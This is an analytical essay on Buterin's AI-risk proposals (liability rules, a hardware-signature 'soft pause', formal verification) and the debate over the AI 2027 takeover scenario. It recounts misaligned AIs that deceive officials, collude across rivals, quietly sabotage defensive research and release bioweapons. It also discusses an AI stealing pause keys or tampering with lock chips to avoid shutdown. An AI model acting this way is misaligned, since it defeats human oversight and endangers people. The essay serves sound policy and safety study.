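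The deployer, which offers the model as a service, is better placed to prevent that. It can refuse requests and cut off customers, and it usually has more money than they do. Buterin considers deployer liability reasonable. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues for a stricter version, in which a company that deploys an AI answers for its actions as if the company had taken them itself. For offences that depend on intent, a court would consider whether the AI had it. The idea has a precedent, since employers already answer for much of what their employees do at work.

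Developers control the training, so liability gives them a reason to find dangerous behaviour before release. With open-source models, however, the developer can't supervise later use, and people who run a model themselves have no deployer. Buterin thought this problem manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. He also suggested a sort of tax on control, requiring anyone who keeps control of what they build to use, say, 20 per cent of that control for public purposes. However, a developer could escape the tax by publishing the model, and nobody could then withdraw it.

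Liability is least effective against the worst disasters. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1 per cent of it, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Buterin accepts that liability doesn't apply to armies either.

### A hospital with hijacked servers

Buterin would also put liability on the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while carrying out a catastrophically harmful action. They would be liable even if they did not build, sell or use the AI, which would give them a reason to harden their equipment.

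Suppose an AI has a 1 in 100 chance each year of seizing a hospital's servers and using them to attack a city's water supply, doing $500 million of harm. Better security would cost the hospital $300,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1 in 500. An attack would cost the hospital itself $2 million, and the law might also make it pay for a tenth of the harm to the city, or $50 million.

| Situation | What the hospital could lose | Value of better security per year | Worth $300,000? |
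|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2 million | $16,000 | No |
| Liable for a tenth of the harm | $52 million | $416,000 | Yes |
| Liable, but with only $20 million in assets | $20 million | $160,000 | No |

The third column is the fall in the yearly risk, 0.8 percentage points, times the possible loss. Compulsory insurance could make the better security worthwhile for the poorer hospital. An insurer covering the $50 million would expect to pay out $500,000 a year without the better security and $100,000 with it, so it could offer a discount of up to $400,000. The insurer would need some way to check the servers, and would in effect become the hospital's safety inspector.

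The rule would address the problem Peterson and colleagues described, that most organisations have little reason to pay for unusually good security. Buterin doesn't specify whether the hospital would pay only if it was careless. If so, it could protect itself in court by following the usual security advice, which Peterson and colleagues thought was inadequate. If it had to pay regardless, it would have a reason to make sure its security works, but an attack that nobody could have stopped could ruin even a careful hospital.

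Holding the hospital liable may also miss the people who could do the most to prevent the problem. *Principles For Product Liability* recommends, as a loose rule, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the problem most cheaply. A hospital can disconnect an old server, but it relies on the company that wrote its software to repair flaws in it, and one repair protects every customer. Hospitals facing liability might push their suppliers to do better, though a small hospital has little bargaining power.

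The rule would also rarely apply, because Buterin limits it to catastrophes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 took over real equipment but did not cause a catastrophe, so Hugging Face would have owed nothing. Managers tend to neglect a legal risk that they have never seen anyone pay for. Insurance premiums may matter more than lawsuits, because companies pay premiums every year.

Buterin thinks liability could encourage other defences too, and mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising. But he doesn't want liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits would keep small developers out.

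### Three signatures a week

The soft pause would reduce the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Buterin would use it if an AI close to superintelligence began to act in ways that risked catastrophe. It would apply to industrial AI hardware, such as the specialised chips in data centres, but not to laptops.

Buterin prefers to build the pause into the machines. Governments could instead register this hardware and verify its location in advance, then order the owners to switch it off, but a government that can give this order can also exempt its own army.

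Each new industrial machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it has three digital signatures, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Every week, the three bodies would sign a message allowing AI hardware to run for another seven days, and the machines would download and check the signatures. If any body refused to sign, all the machines would stop at the end of the week.

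The message would not name any machine, so the same three signatures would work in every data centre in the world. If the bodies released them to a hospital network or a favoured company, others could copy them. The bodies might still sign in secret and pass the signatures to one army. Buterin proposed an optional safeguard to prevent this, in which the chips would also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone could see them.

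Buterin expects the plan to put little burden on developers until the pause begins. He expects computing power to stay important as AI methods change, and thinks cutting it by 90 to 99 percent could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it.

Such an AI would have a strong reason to defeat the lock first. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged, could steal the three keys or tamper with the chips to keep running without the weekly signature. The pause therefore depends on hardening, as does the stricter hardware Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023, which requires a mathematical proof before it runs a program.

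### Eighteen days of progress

If a pause removes 95 per cent of computing power for a year, and AI progress is proportional to computing power, AI would make about 18 days' worth of its usual progress that year (0.05 × 365), and defenders would gain the other 347 days. A 90 per cent cut would allow about 37 days of progress, and a 99 per cent cut fewer than four.

Progress is unlikely to be exactly proportional to computing power. Researchers would keep developing ideas, and scarcity would push them to drop the least useful experiments and look for methods that need less computation. If progress depends on the square root of computing power, for example, a year with 95 per cent less of it would still produce 22 per cent of the usual progress, or 82 days' worth. Progress could also slow more than proportionally, since the largest training runs may be impossible on the remaining hardware.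 Developers might make up some of the delay afterwards, because they could restart with a year's worth of untested ideas and, if factories kept making chips during the pause, more hardware than before.

Whether 347 days is enough depends on how people use them. Buterin writes that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. The Covid vaccines were developed in wartime mode in less than a year, when the previous record was about four years, which is a large improvement but far less than a hundredfold.

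The pause would also leave defenders without most of their AI. In the same essay, Buterin counts AI among the tools that make the remaining work faster. The chips that train new models can also run the models that find and repair software flaws, and an all-or-nothing pause can't exempt the chips defenders use. This seems to me the design's largest drawback, and Buterin doesn't discuss it.

### Old chips, cheating and vetoes

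Buterin's lock would go only into new hardware, so chips already sold would keep running through a pause. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new machine had the lock from now on, the old machines' share would fall to 10 per cent in 3.3 years and to 1 per cent in 6.6. Buterin assumes superintelligence is perhaps five years away, so even the weakest version of the pause would be ready in time only if governments agreed on it almost at once. Until the old machines' share had fallen far enough, governments would have to find those machines and shut them down by other means.

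A country might also build machines without the lock, or remove it. Buterin proposes random inspections, but inspectors need permission to enter, and he had warned that slowdowns reward whoever cheats most. One critic on X called the plan naive without military enforcement. Coinlive reports that Buterin agreed it was a daunting task and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. That is fair, but it doesn't address what to do about a country that refuses to comply.

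The permission system would also be a new centre of power. *The Pause Button Nobody Owns* (Freese, 2026) argues that a real pause button is more a political authority than a technical feature, and that it should belong to someone outside the AI race. Buterin's three international bodies meet that condition in principle, but he doesn't say which bodies they would be or who would appoint their leaders.

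Because all three bodies must sign, each has a veto over running the machines, which protects well against a reckless majority. But a government that controlled one body could threaten to stop AI everywhere, and a hacker who destroyed one key might stop it by accident. Using the veto would also hurt the government's own AI industry, so the threat would be most credible from a country with little AI to lose.

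Part of Buterin's reply to all such complaints is that the pause need not last. He calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", because he expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Both are meant to gain time for the defences in his first essay.

### From a data-centre ban to verification

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Buterin opposed it, and Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* describes his alternative as a pause button for emergencies. Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres* (2025) says he feared a halt would hurt smaller and decentralised projects. Unlike a building ban, which leaves all existing computers running, the soft pause lets construction continue but can turn nearly everything off.

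Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill, which Sanders's office announced on 25 March 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. By November Buterin had moved closer to their position. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he now backed slowing the race to build data centres. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argued for targeting the hardware itself.

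The public might support some kind of slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. But people who want slower development may not want to lose the AI they use at work, and the poll had no question about that trade-off.

The technology is further behind. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), Perrigo described a small group of engineers working on it in August. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville) judged that the tools for checking what data centres compute were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, because outsiders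 could check that they were not training forbidden models.

Exempting permitted work would avoid much of the harm of a pause, since hospitals and software defenders could keep their AI. It would also give up the feature Buterin valued most, the lack of exemptions, because a government could try to get its army's work permitted.

### How much central control this accepts

Liability requires courts, but it leaves people free to act without asking permission. The soft pause would require much more central control. Three bodies would decide whether almost any large AI system in the world could run, and inspectors would look for violations. Buterin accepts this only in an emergency, for a year or two, and on equal terms for everyone.

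Buterin has consistently favoured equal terms over letting one group take the lead. In the 2025 essay he rejected Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits on its computers. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes the same objection to a gentler plan defended by the blogger Scott Alexander. Under that plan, safety-minded companies would race ahead, pause among themselves at the critical moment and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to open domination, because in both cases the leading group trusts itself with the power. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he would combine public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

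The hardware could enforce equal terms, because the signatures work for everyone or for no one, but it could not enforce the other conditions. One body could declare an emergency on weak evidence, or refuse to sign week after week, and nothing in the design would restore the machines after two years. Engineers could add a date after which the chips run without permission, but Buterin doesn't propose one.

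His safeguard against extending the scheme to personal devices is weaker still. He expects people to resist because having to go online once a week for a signature would be annoying, but most phones already go online many times a day without their owners noticing. If laptops can do a supercomputer's work within five years, governments that have come to rely on the pause will have a strong reason to put the lock in laptops too.

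## The dispute over whether a hardened world could resist superintelligence

In 2023 Buterin left open whether any defence could hold against a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking. He returned to the question in July 2025, in reply to a widely read story about how such an AI might kill everyone. The answer matters for his whole programme, because a soft pause only gains time to build defences, and that time is of little use if the defences would fail anyway.

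Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the story, AI 2027, with Scott Alexander and others that April. It describes the next few years of AI progress in detail and has two endings, and Buterin replied to the worse one.

### How the scenario ends

Late in 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival called DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials over with good advice and ordinary lobbying, and during 2028 they give it a large role in the economy and the armed forces.

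DeepCent's AI is misaligned too. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a new system, Consensus-1, replaces both of them. Officials believe it will serve both countries, but it carries out a bargain between the AIs. Its robot factories spread until people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

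In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin expects slower progress than in the AI 2027 scenario, but he leaves the dates aside. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

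In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) saw no contradiction. He imagined that during 2028 the leading companies would buy, join or crush their competitors, so the cures would come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's own AIs. Nobody else would have an AI strong enough to install the filters in time.

### Filters and tests against a quiet plague

Buterin gives rough estimates of how much defences could reduce the spread of an airborne disease: fourfold from better air, threefold from telling people within hours that they are infected so that they can isolate, and 1.5-fold from a crude boost to the immune system in the airways. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction. He puts the total at 10 to 20 times, which he considers enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

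An engineered disease could spread faster than measles. On 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined a plague that each victim passes to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would lower that number to exactly one, which is not quite enough to make the outbreak shrink, and a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.8. The estimate also relies on a test that recognises the disease. Without the test, each victim would still infect three others. Ordinary PCR tests detect only known genetic sequences, so Buterin wants machines that continuously sequence whatever is in the environment and flag new viruses.

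He admits that none of this covers mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). But he does not think the defence has to be complete. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from an attack that only half succeeds, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

This is a better argument than the multiplication, and it fits the scenario, in which Consensus-1 delays its betrayal to be sure of winning. However, a patient AI can use the delay to get rid of the defences.

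Kokotajlo conceded that reality would probably be messier than the scenario, and more like a war than a single clean strike. He still expected people to lose once the company and the government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, because it would be more skilled than they were and also in a stronger position. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to Buterin's method of taking the AI's weapons one by one and showing how each could fail. Demski thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that people can think of.

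On its own, Demski's objection would count against every defence, including good ones. Greater skill doesn't always win. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will often lose to a strong club player. The objection has more force when the attacker still has many options. For example, a commenter called Viliam suggested that the AI could poison the drinking water while releasing the virus, and keep a list of everyone who owned a filter.

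Demski also asked who would make the defences. If the best AIs are all allied, they can fail to develop the defence that would stop them, or develop a poor version. The researcher Tom Davidson thought OpenBrain's staff could catch this by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. It would be suspicious if the AI had missed a very good idea that the experts had included.

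Kokotajlo answered that the AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects and omit only those that would work against it. He doubted that enough of the staff would ever agree on what the omissions meant, but granted that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different situation. Davidson's test could therefore help people who are already suspicious, though in the scenario the committee voted to continue despite warnings.

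### Whether software runs out of flaws

According to Buterin, the biological defences depend on three conditions. Physical security must be run by local authorities that are not all controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everybody's defences at once. It must also not control the news and public debate so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin expects defenders to eventually win against hackers. An attacker who has the only superhuman bug finder will find many flaws at first. Once developers have similar tools, they can run them on every program before releasing it and leave the attacker nothing to find. He still expects some bugs to remain, partly because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and partly because companies will use better tools to write more code. He thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

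His evidence for this is thin. It is a chart of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. He argues more convincingly that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot produce code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, had already described a mechanism that could produce the result Buterin expects. They asked what happens when both sides invest more. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. If each side's discoveries are random and independent, the average number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

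S = A × (N − D) / N

where neither A nor D can exceed N. For a program with ten flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Left for an attacker who works equally hard | Left for an attacker who works twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search for flaws, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because each has found only a few and they are rarely the same ones. Later it helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. A small defending army leaves gaps in a long front where an attacker can concentrate, but a large enough army can fill them. They think France would plausibly have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost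 was one reason the Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border.

The table's last column supports Buterin's position. An attacker who works twice as hard gains a great deal in the middle rows, but nothing once the defender has found all ten flaws. A weaker defender can therefore win, provided that the flaws are finite, nobody adds new ones and the defender can find them all. Superintelligence threatens the last condition most. If it can recognise kinds of flaw that the defender's AI would never notice, the defender will not find all ten flaws however much it spends.

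Defenders also do better when both sides' tools find the same flaws. Demski worried that companies train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. This similarity makes the AIs more likely to share a hidden fault in their goals, but it also makes the defender's AI more likely to find the flaws that the attacker's AI finds.

More investment does not always end up favouring defence. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target. If the attacker fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

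They left attacks with pathogens for future work. Clean air seems more like the filled front than like the interceptors, because an outbreak shrinks by itself once enough rooms have filters. But it doesn't protect against a disease that spreads by another route.

Kokotajlo's main reply was that secure computers would not be enough. Even if France's power grid withstood superintelligent hackers, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. He accepted that Buterin's conditions could prevent a total victory in a single strike, the outcome Buterin mainly disputes. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that a government might buy its military AI from several companies so that no single system commanded the whole army, but he worried that the systems might all be misaligned and work together.

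### An adviser on your side

To counter persuasion by a superintelligence, Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. People would then face a superintelligent persuader with the help of an AI only slightly less capable. He also wants a less uniform internet, where no single platform reaches everyone. He admits that universal adoption is unlikely within a few years, but thinks protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions may be enough, and many of them already consult several AIs.

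Kokotajlo replied that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain wrongly believes it has. DeepCent's AI might be strong enough to act as a check, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders would not trust it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. He was arguing that people seldom build defences ahead of time, even when they can, and Buterin's own complaint about missing air filters supports this.

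A loyal adviser might also look only for false statements, but Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful, which it can do without saying anything false. The adviser would need to work out whether Agent-5 was misaligned. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to evaluate this by 2028 than whether they could build a trustworthy AI of their own.

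### The four premises

The case for a hardened world needs four premises, and the two sides agree about more of them than the argument suggests.

| Premise | Buterin | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have AI nearly as capable as the attacker's | Accepts it if people keep AI widely spread | Kokotajlo rejects it, because he expects two companies to control the best AI |
| Defenders can deploy protection as fast as attackers can deploy weapons | Accepts it at the pace of building the scenario describes | Kokotajlo accepts it if a loyal rival AI does the work; Yudkowsky doubts that people would start in time |
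| No single failure is fatal | Accepts it for biological attacks, with several layers of defence | Demski expects the AI to find a method nobody has prepared for |
| The defenders' own AI is loyal | Assumes it | Kokotajlo and Finnveden think it may well be false |

Buterin's own argument somewhat weakens the third premise. The layers of defense against disease back one another up, but he says they all depend on his three conditions, so losing any one condition could undo every layer.

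Disagreement about the first premise is partly about how large a lead must be to decide the outcome. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lead would be too large. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI loyal would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lead would matter little, because both a takeover and the defences against it require years of physical construction.

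Buterin had said on 80,000 Hours that whether a hardened world could resist superintelligence depends on how AI improves. If capability doubles every six months, a company six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the leader becomes 64 times (2⁶) as capable as that company. The worst case is a sudden leap, in which whoever finds some new method first can use it to find all the others before anyone else. Davidson's point about slow construction is strongest when growth is steady and weakest after such a leap, because a superintelligence might need much less construction than people expect.

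Loyalty is the most important of the four, because strong AI that builds defences quickly doesn't help if it is on the attacker's side. Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained if there were no loyal one among them. The American and Chinese AIs do this in the scenario.

Davidson asked why none of the AIs would side with people. One AI could report the others, and people can back their promises with courts, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust one another. An AI that wanted only modest resources might be easy to satisfy. Finnveden supported offering such deals, but thought people would probably fail to offer enough. He also expected that people would be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others once the AIs passed some level of capability. Thane Ruthenis,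 another commenter, argued that people could neither check nor enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, so it would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. Deals therefore look most promising with AIs not far above human ability, whose claims people can still check.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing what people build, when events change course and why the misaligned AIs then fail. He expected the loyal advisers to be a problem because nobody would be able to build them until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. The challenge is fair because Buterin explains what each defence would do but seldom says who would have installed it by a given year.

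### Attackers and defenders in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet test defences against a superintelligence, but there is evidence about weaker AI, nearly all of it from computer security. In September 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) judged that AI had, on balance, helped defenders so far, by letting them do more and respond to attacks in real time. CNAS (2025) warned that this might not last. For example, the best models are increasingly expensive to run, which may favour a rich attacker who can concentrate on a few valuable targets.

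*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports controlled contests between AI agents attacking and defending computer systems. The results challenged the claim that AI favours attackers, but how well the defenders did depended heavily on what counted as success. A defender can sometimes remove a vulnerability by breaking the service that contains it, which would not help a hospital that needs the service.

The news for defenders was more mixed in 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that people without special skills could now use AI to carry out cyberattacks. It also found that agents had become too capable for the simpler tests, and called for more realistic ones with active defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) described changes in the balance between attackers and defenders as potentially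 significant but difficult to measure. It said that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the means of keeping systems secure, and that defenders still had to protect everything while an attacker needed to succeed only once.

There are also reasons to expect defenders to gain more in the long run. An article in Lawfare argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that automation helps detection more than deception. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* pointed out that the company had detected the intruders almost at once with help from its own AI agents. But the intruders had still got in, and an attack that kills people quickly would leave little time to respond. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if they keep up with the faster discovery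 of flaws, but calls this far from guaranteed.

Several of these sources predict that attackers will benefit first and defenders later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. So far, the evidence for attackers' gains is stronger than the evidence for defenders' later gains. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* adds that defensive abilities do not necessarily grow as fast as offensive ones.

### Resilience for a normal technology

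The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the scenario's starting point. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and that its effects will take decades. AI methods may improve suddenly, but companies then need time to turn them into products, and people need time to reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

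Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea, and they expect people to stay in control of AI. They therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In their view, hardening is enough because it only has to deal with accidents, criminals and hostile states, and because society has time to adapt.

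This is the strongest case for relying on hardening alone, but slow adoption also delays defences. A hospital needs a budget, tests and approval before it replaces its computers, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. The case also depends on the risks coming mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

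Programmers have also adopted AI faster than the essay suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) counts the rapid takeover by coding agents in early 2026 among the successes of AI 2027. Hospitals and power companies may not change as quickly. But if attackers adopt AI as fast as programmers while defenders move at the pace of hospitals, normal technology could still produce a dangerous gap.

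### What each answer means for policy

If Buterin is right, a single dominant AI is dangerous even when well-meaning people build it, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore opposes racing to beat China and favours spreading AI widely, including through open models and publicly funded AI, so that defenders are never far behind. He does not want to speed up the most advanced AI, even if it is developed openly, and would still slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on advanced hardware. He also supports alignment research and more openness from AI companies. He would put more effort into protecting potential victims and less into stopping potential attackers.

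Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, including the dangers of a single dominant AI and of hostility to open source. But he thought it was impractical to protect every potential victim from superintelligence, so people have to make sure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy. He compared this to police hunting murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't practical.

If he is right, people must not build a superintelligence until they know how to make it loyal. *AI 2040* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten explains that they would then hold AI at about the level of the greatest human minds and use it to work on alignment.

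The plan relies heavily on hardening, but it hardens the data centres that hold the AI instead of the rest of the world. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search people for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten article, says none of this would contain a true superintelligence. Both sides therefore trust hardening against AI of roughly human ability but disagree about how far beyond that it would work.

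The deal could also fail. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* feared that researchers would learn to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspectors of large data centres would miss. In that case a hardened world might be the only protection left, even if a poor one. RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as the risk from AI grows more severe and spreads more easily.

Much of Buterin's programme is therefore worth carrying out even if he is wrong about superintelligence. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists faster work on resilience among measures that should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared AI never arrives. For example, air filters prevent ordinary flu, and secure software stops ordinary thieves. The case for releasing a very powerful open model depends much more on Buterin being right, because nobody can recall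 the model if the defences turn out to be too weak.

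## Mathematical proof as a way to secure systems

Buterin's answer to AI 2027 relies on defenders finding every flaw in the software that keeps people alive. Testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none are left. Formal verification can rule out the kinds of flaw it covers, because it proves that the program always does what its engineers specified.

In 2013, Omohundro recommended using mathematical proof to secure systems, and in 2026 Buterin called for its use in Ethereum and other critical software. Omohundro and Max Tegmark want proof to limit what AI can do anywhere, while Buterin wants it to protect particular programs from any attack by an AI.

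### The last five flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its developers repair 95. An attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each of the other five, and any one of them is enough to break in. The probability that the attacker finds none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so fixing 95 per cent of the flaws gives the defenders little better than an even chance of keeping the attacker out.

Better AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw. If that chance reaches one in two, a program with five flaws survives with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Even with one flaw, it would survive only half the time.

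A proof can remove a whole class of flaws. Suppose four of a program's last five flaws are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes outside its own space. A proof that the program never does this rules out all four, including any that nobody has noticed, so a cleverer attacker gains nothing by looking for them. The fifth flaw might be a login page that accepts an empty password. The proof doesn't cover that flaw, so the program survives with probability 0.9 against the first attacker and 0.5 against the second.

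### From tests to theorems

*A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) introduces the method with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each of which is the sum of the two before it. Every third number seems to be even, but testing the first thousand would not prove that the pattern holds for the rest.

The proof takes three additions. The sequence begins odd, odd, even. The next three numbers are odd plus even, which is odd, then even plus odd, which is odd, then odd plus odd, which is even. The pattern has repeated, and the same three additions will make it repeat forever. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check an argument like this.

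Engineers can prove things about programs in the same way. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months of 2026. Its main theorem is that any file comes back unchanged after being compressed and then decompressed. The proof covers far more files than anyone could test. But a program that compressed nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so users need a second theorem, or at least a few tests, to know that the library makes files smaller.

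### Hardware that runs only proved code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) assumes that any AGI would be at least as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers. It proposes mathematical proof as a defense that even a hostile AGI could not get around, because no amount of intelligence makes it possible to prove a falsehood.

Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. One proof checker is only 300 lines long. People could leave the search for a proof to an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker. The number of possible proofs multiplies with each step, so it helps to break the problem into parts. If a proof takes 40 steps with two options at each, there are about a trillion possible proofs. Splitting it into two separate 20-step proofs reduces the total to about two million.

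In their plan, people write an exact specification of what a program must and must not do. An AI writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. The hardware checks the proof and will not run the program without it. George Necula introduced such programs in his 1998 thesis and called them proof-carrying code.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to drones, laboratory machines and factories. Secure hardware in each machine would check that an action complied with a formal rule before the machine carried it out. They call these rules provable contracts and say they generalise the smart contracts used on blockchains. Further contracts would govern how people change the rules, for example by setting a voting procedure.

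Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist who wants to make a virus with an AGI's help. The design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it was safe for people. The data centre's chips would not run uncertified AI, the DNA machine would not make the sequence, and the drones would not take off to spread the virus. The terrorist would have to get past all of these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and dangerous biology laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

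It is harder to prove things about the AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks, the basis of today's AI, are probably too messy to prove much about. They propose using networks to discover useful methods, then having another AI extract each method and rewrite it as ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated process that turned a network that had learned to add numbers into a short Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker called it a toy example, and a language model is far more complicated.

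The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI. The paper argues that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AGI may find that way. This is sound for a finite computer that the mathematics describes exactly. But a proof may exist that nobody has found, so a system nobody has proved safe may still be safe. The argument is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that every other approach will fail.

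### Adding a model of the world

Eight months later Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader version of the plan. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept a proven limit on the probability of harm where certainty is impossible. Their approach has three parts:

- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
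- a world model, which predicts what the AI's actions would cause;
- a verifier, which shows how reliably the AI meets the specification if the model is right.

For a self-driving car, the specification might limit the yearly chance of hitting a pedestrian. The world model would describe the car, the road, the weather and how people step off kerbs. The verifier would then calculate whether the car stayed within the limit.

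The authors prefer mathematical proof to testing alone because conditions change. A car that drives a million miles without an accident is probably safe on similar roads, but perhaps not after other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it. The authors also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers with better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

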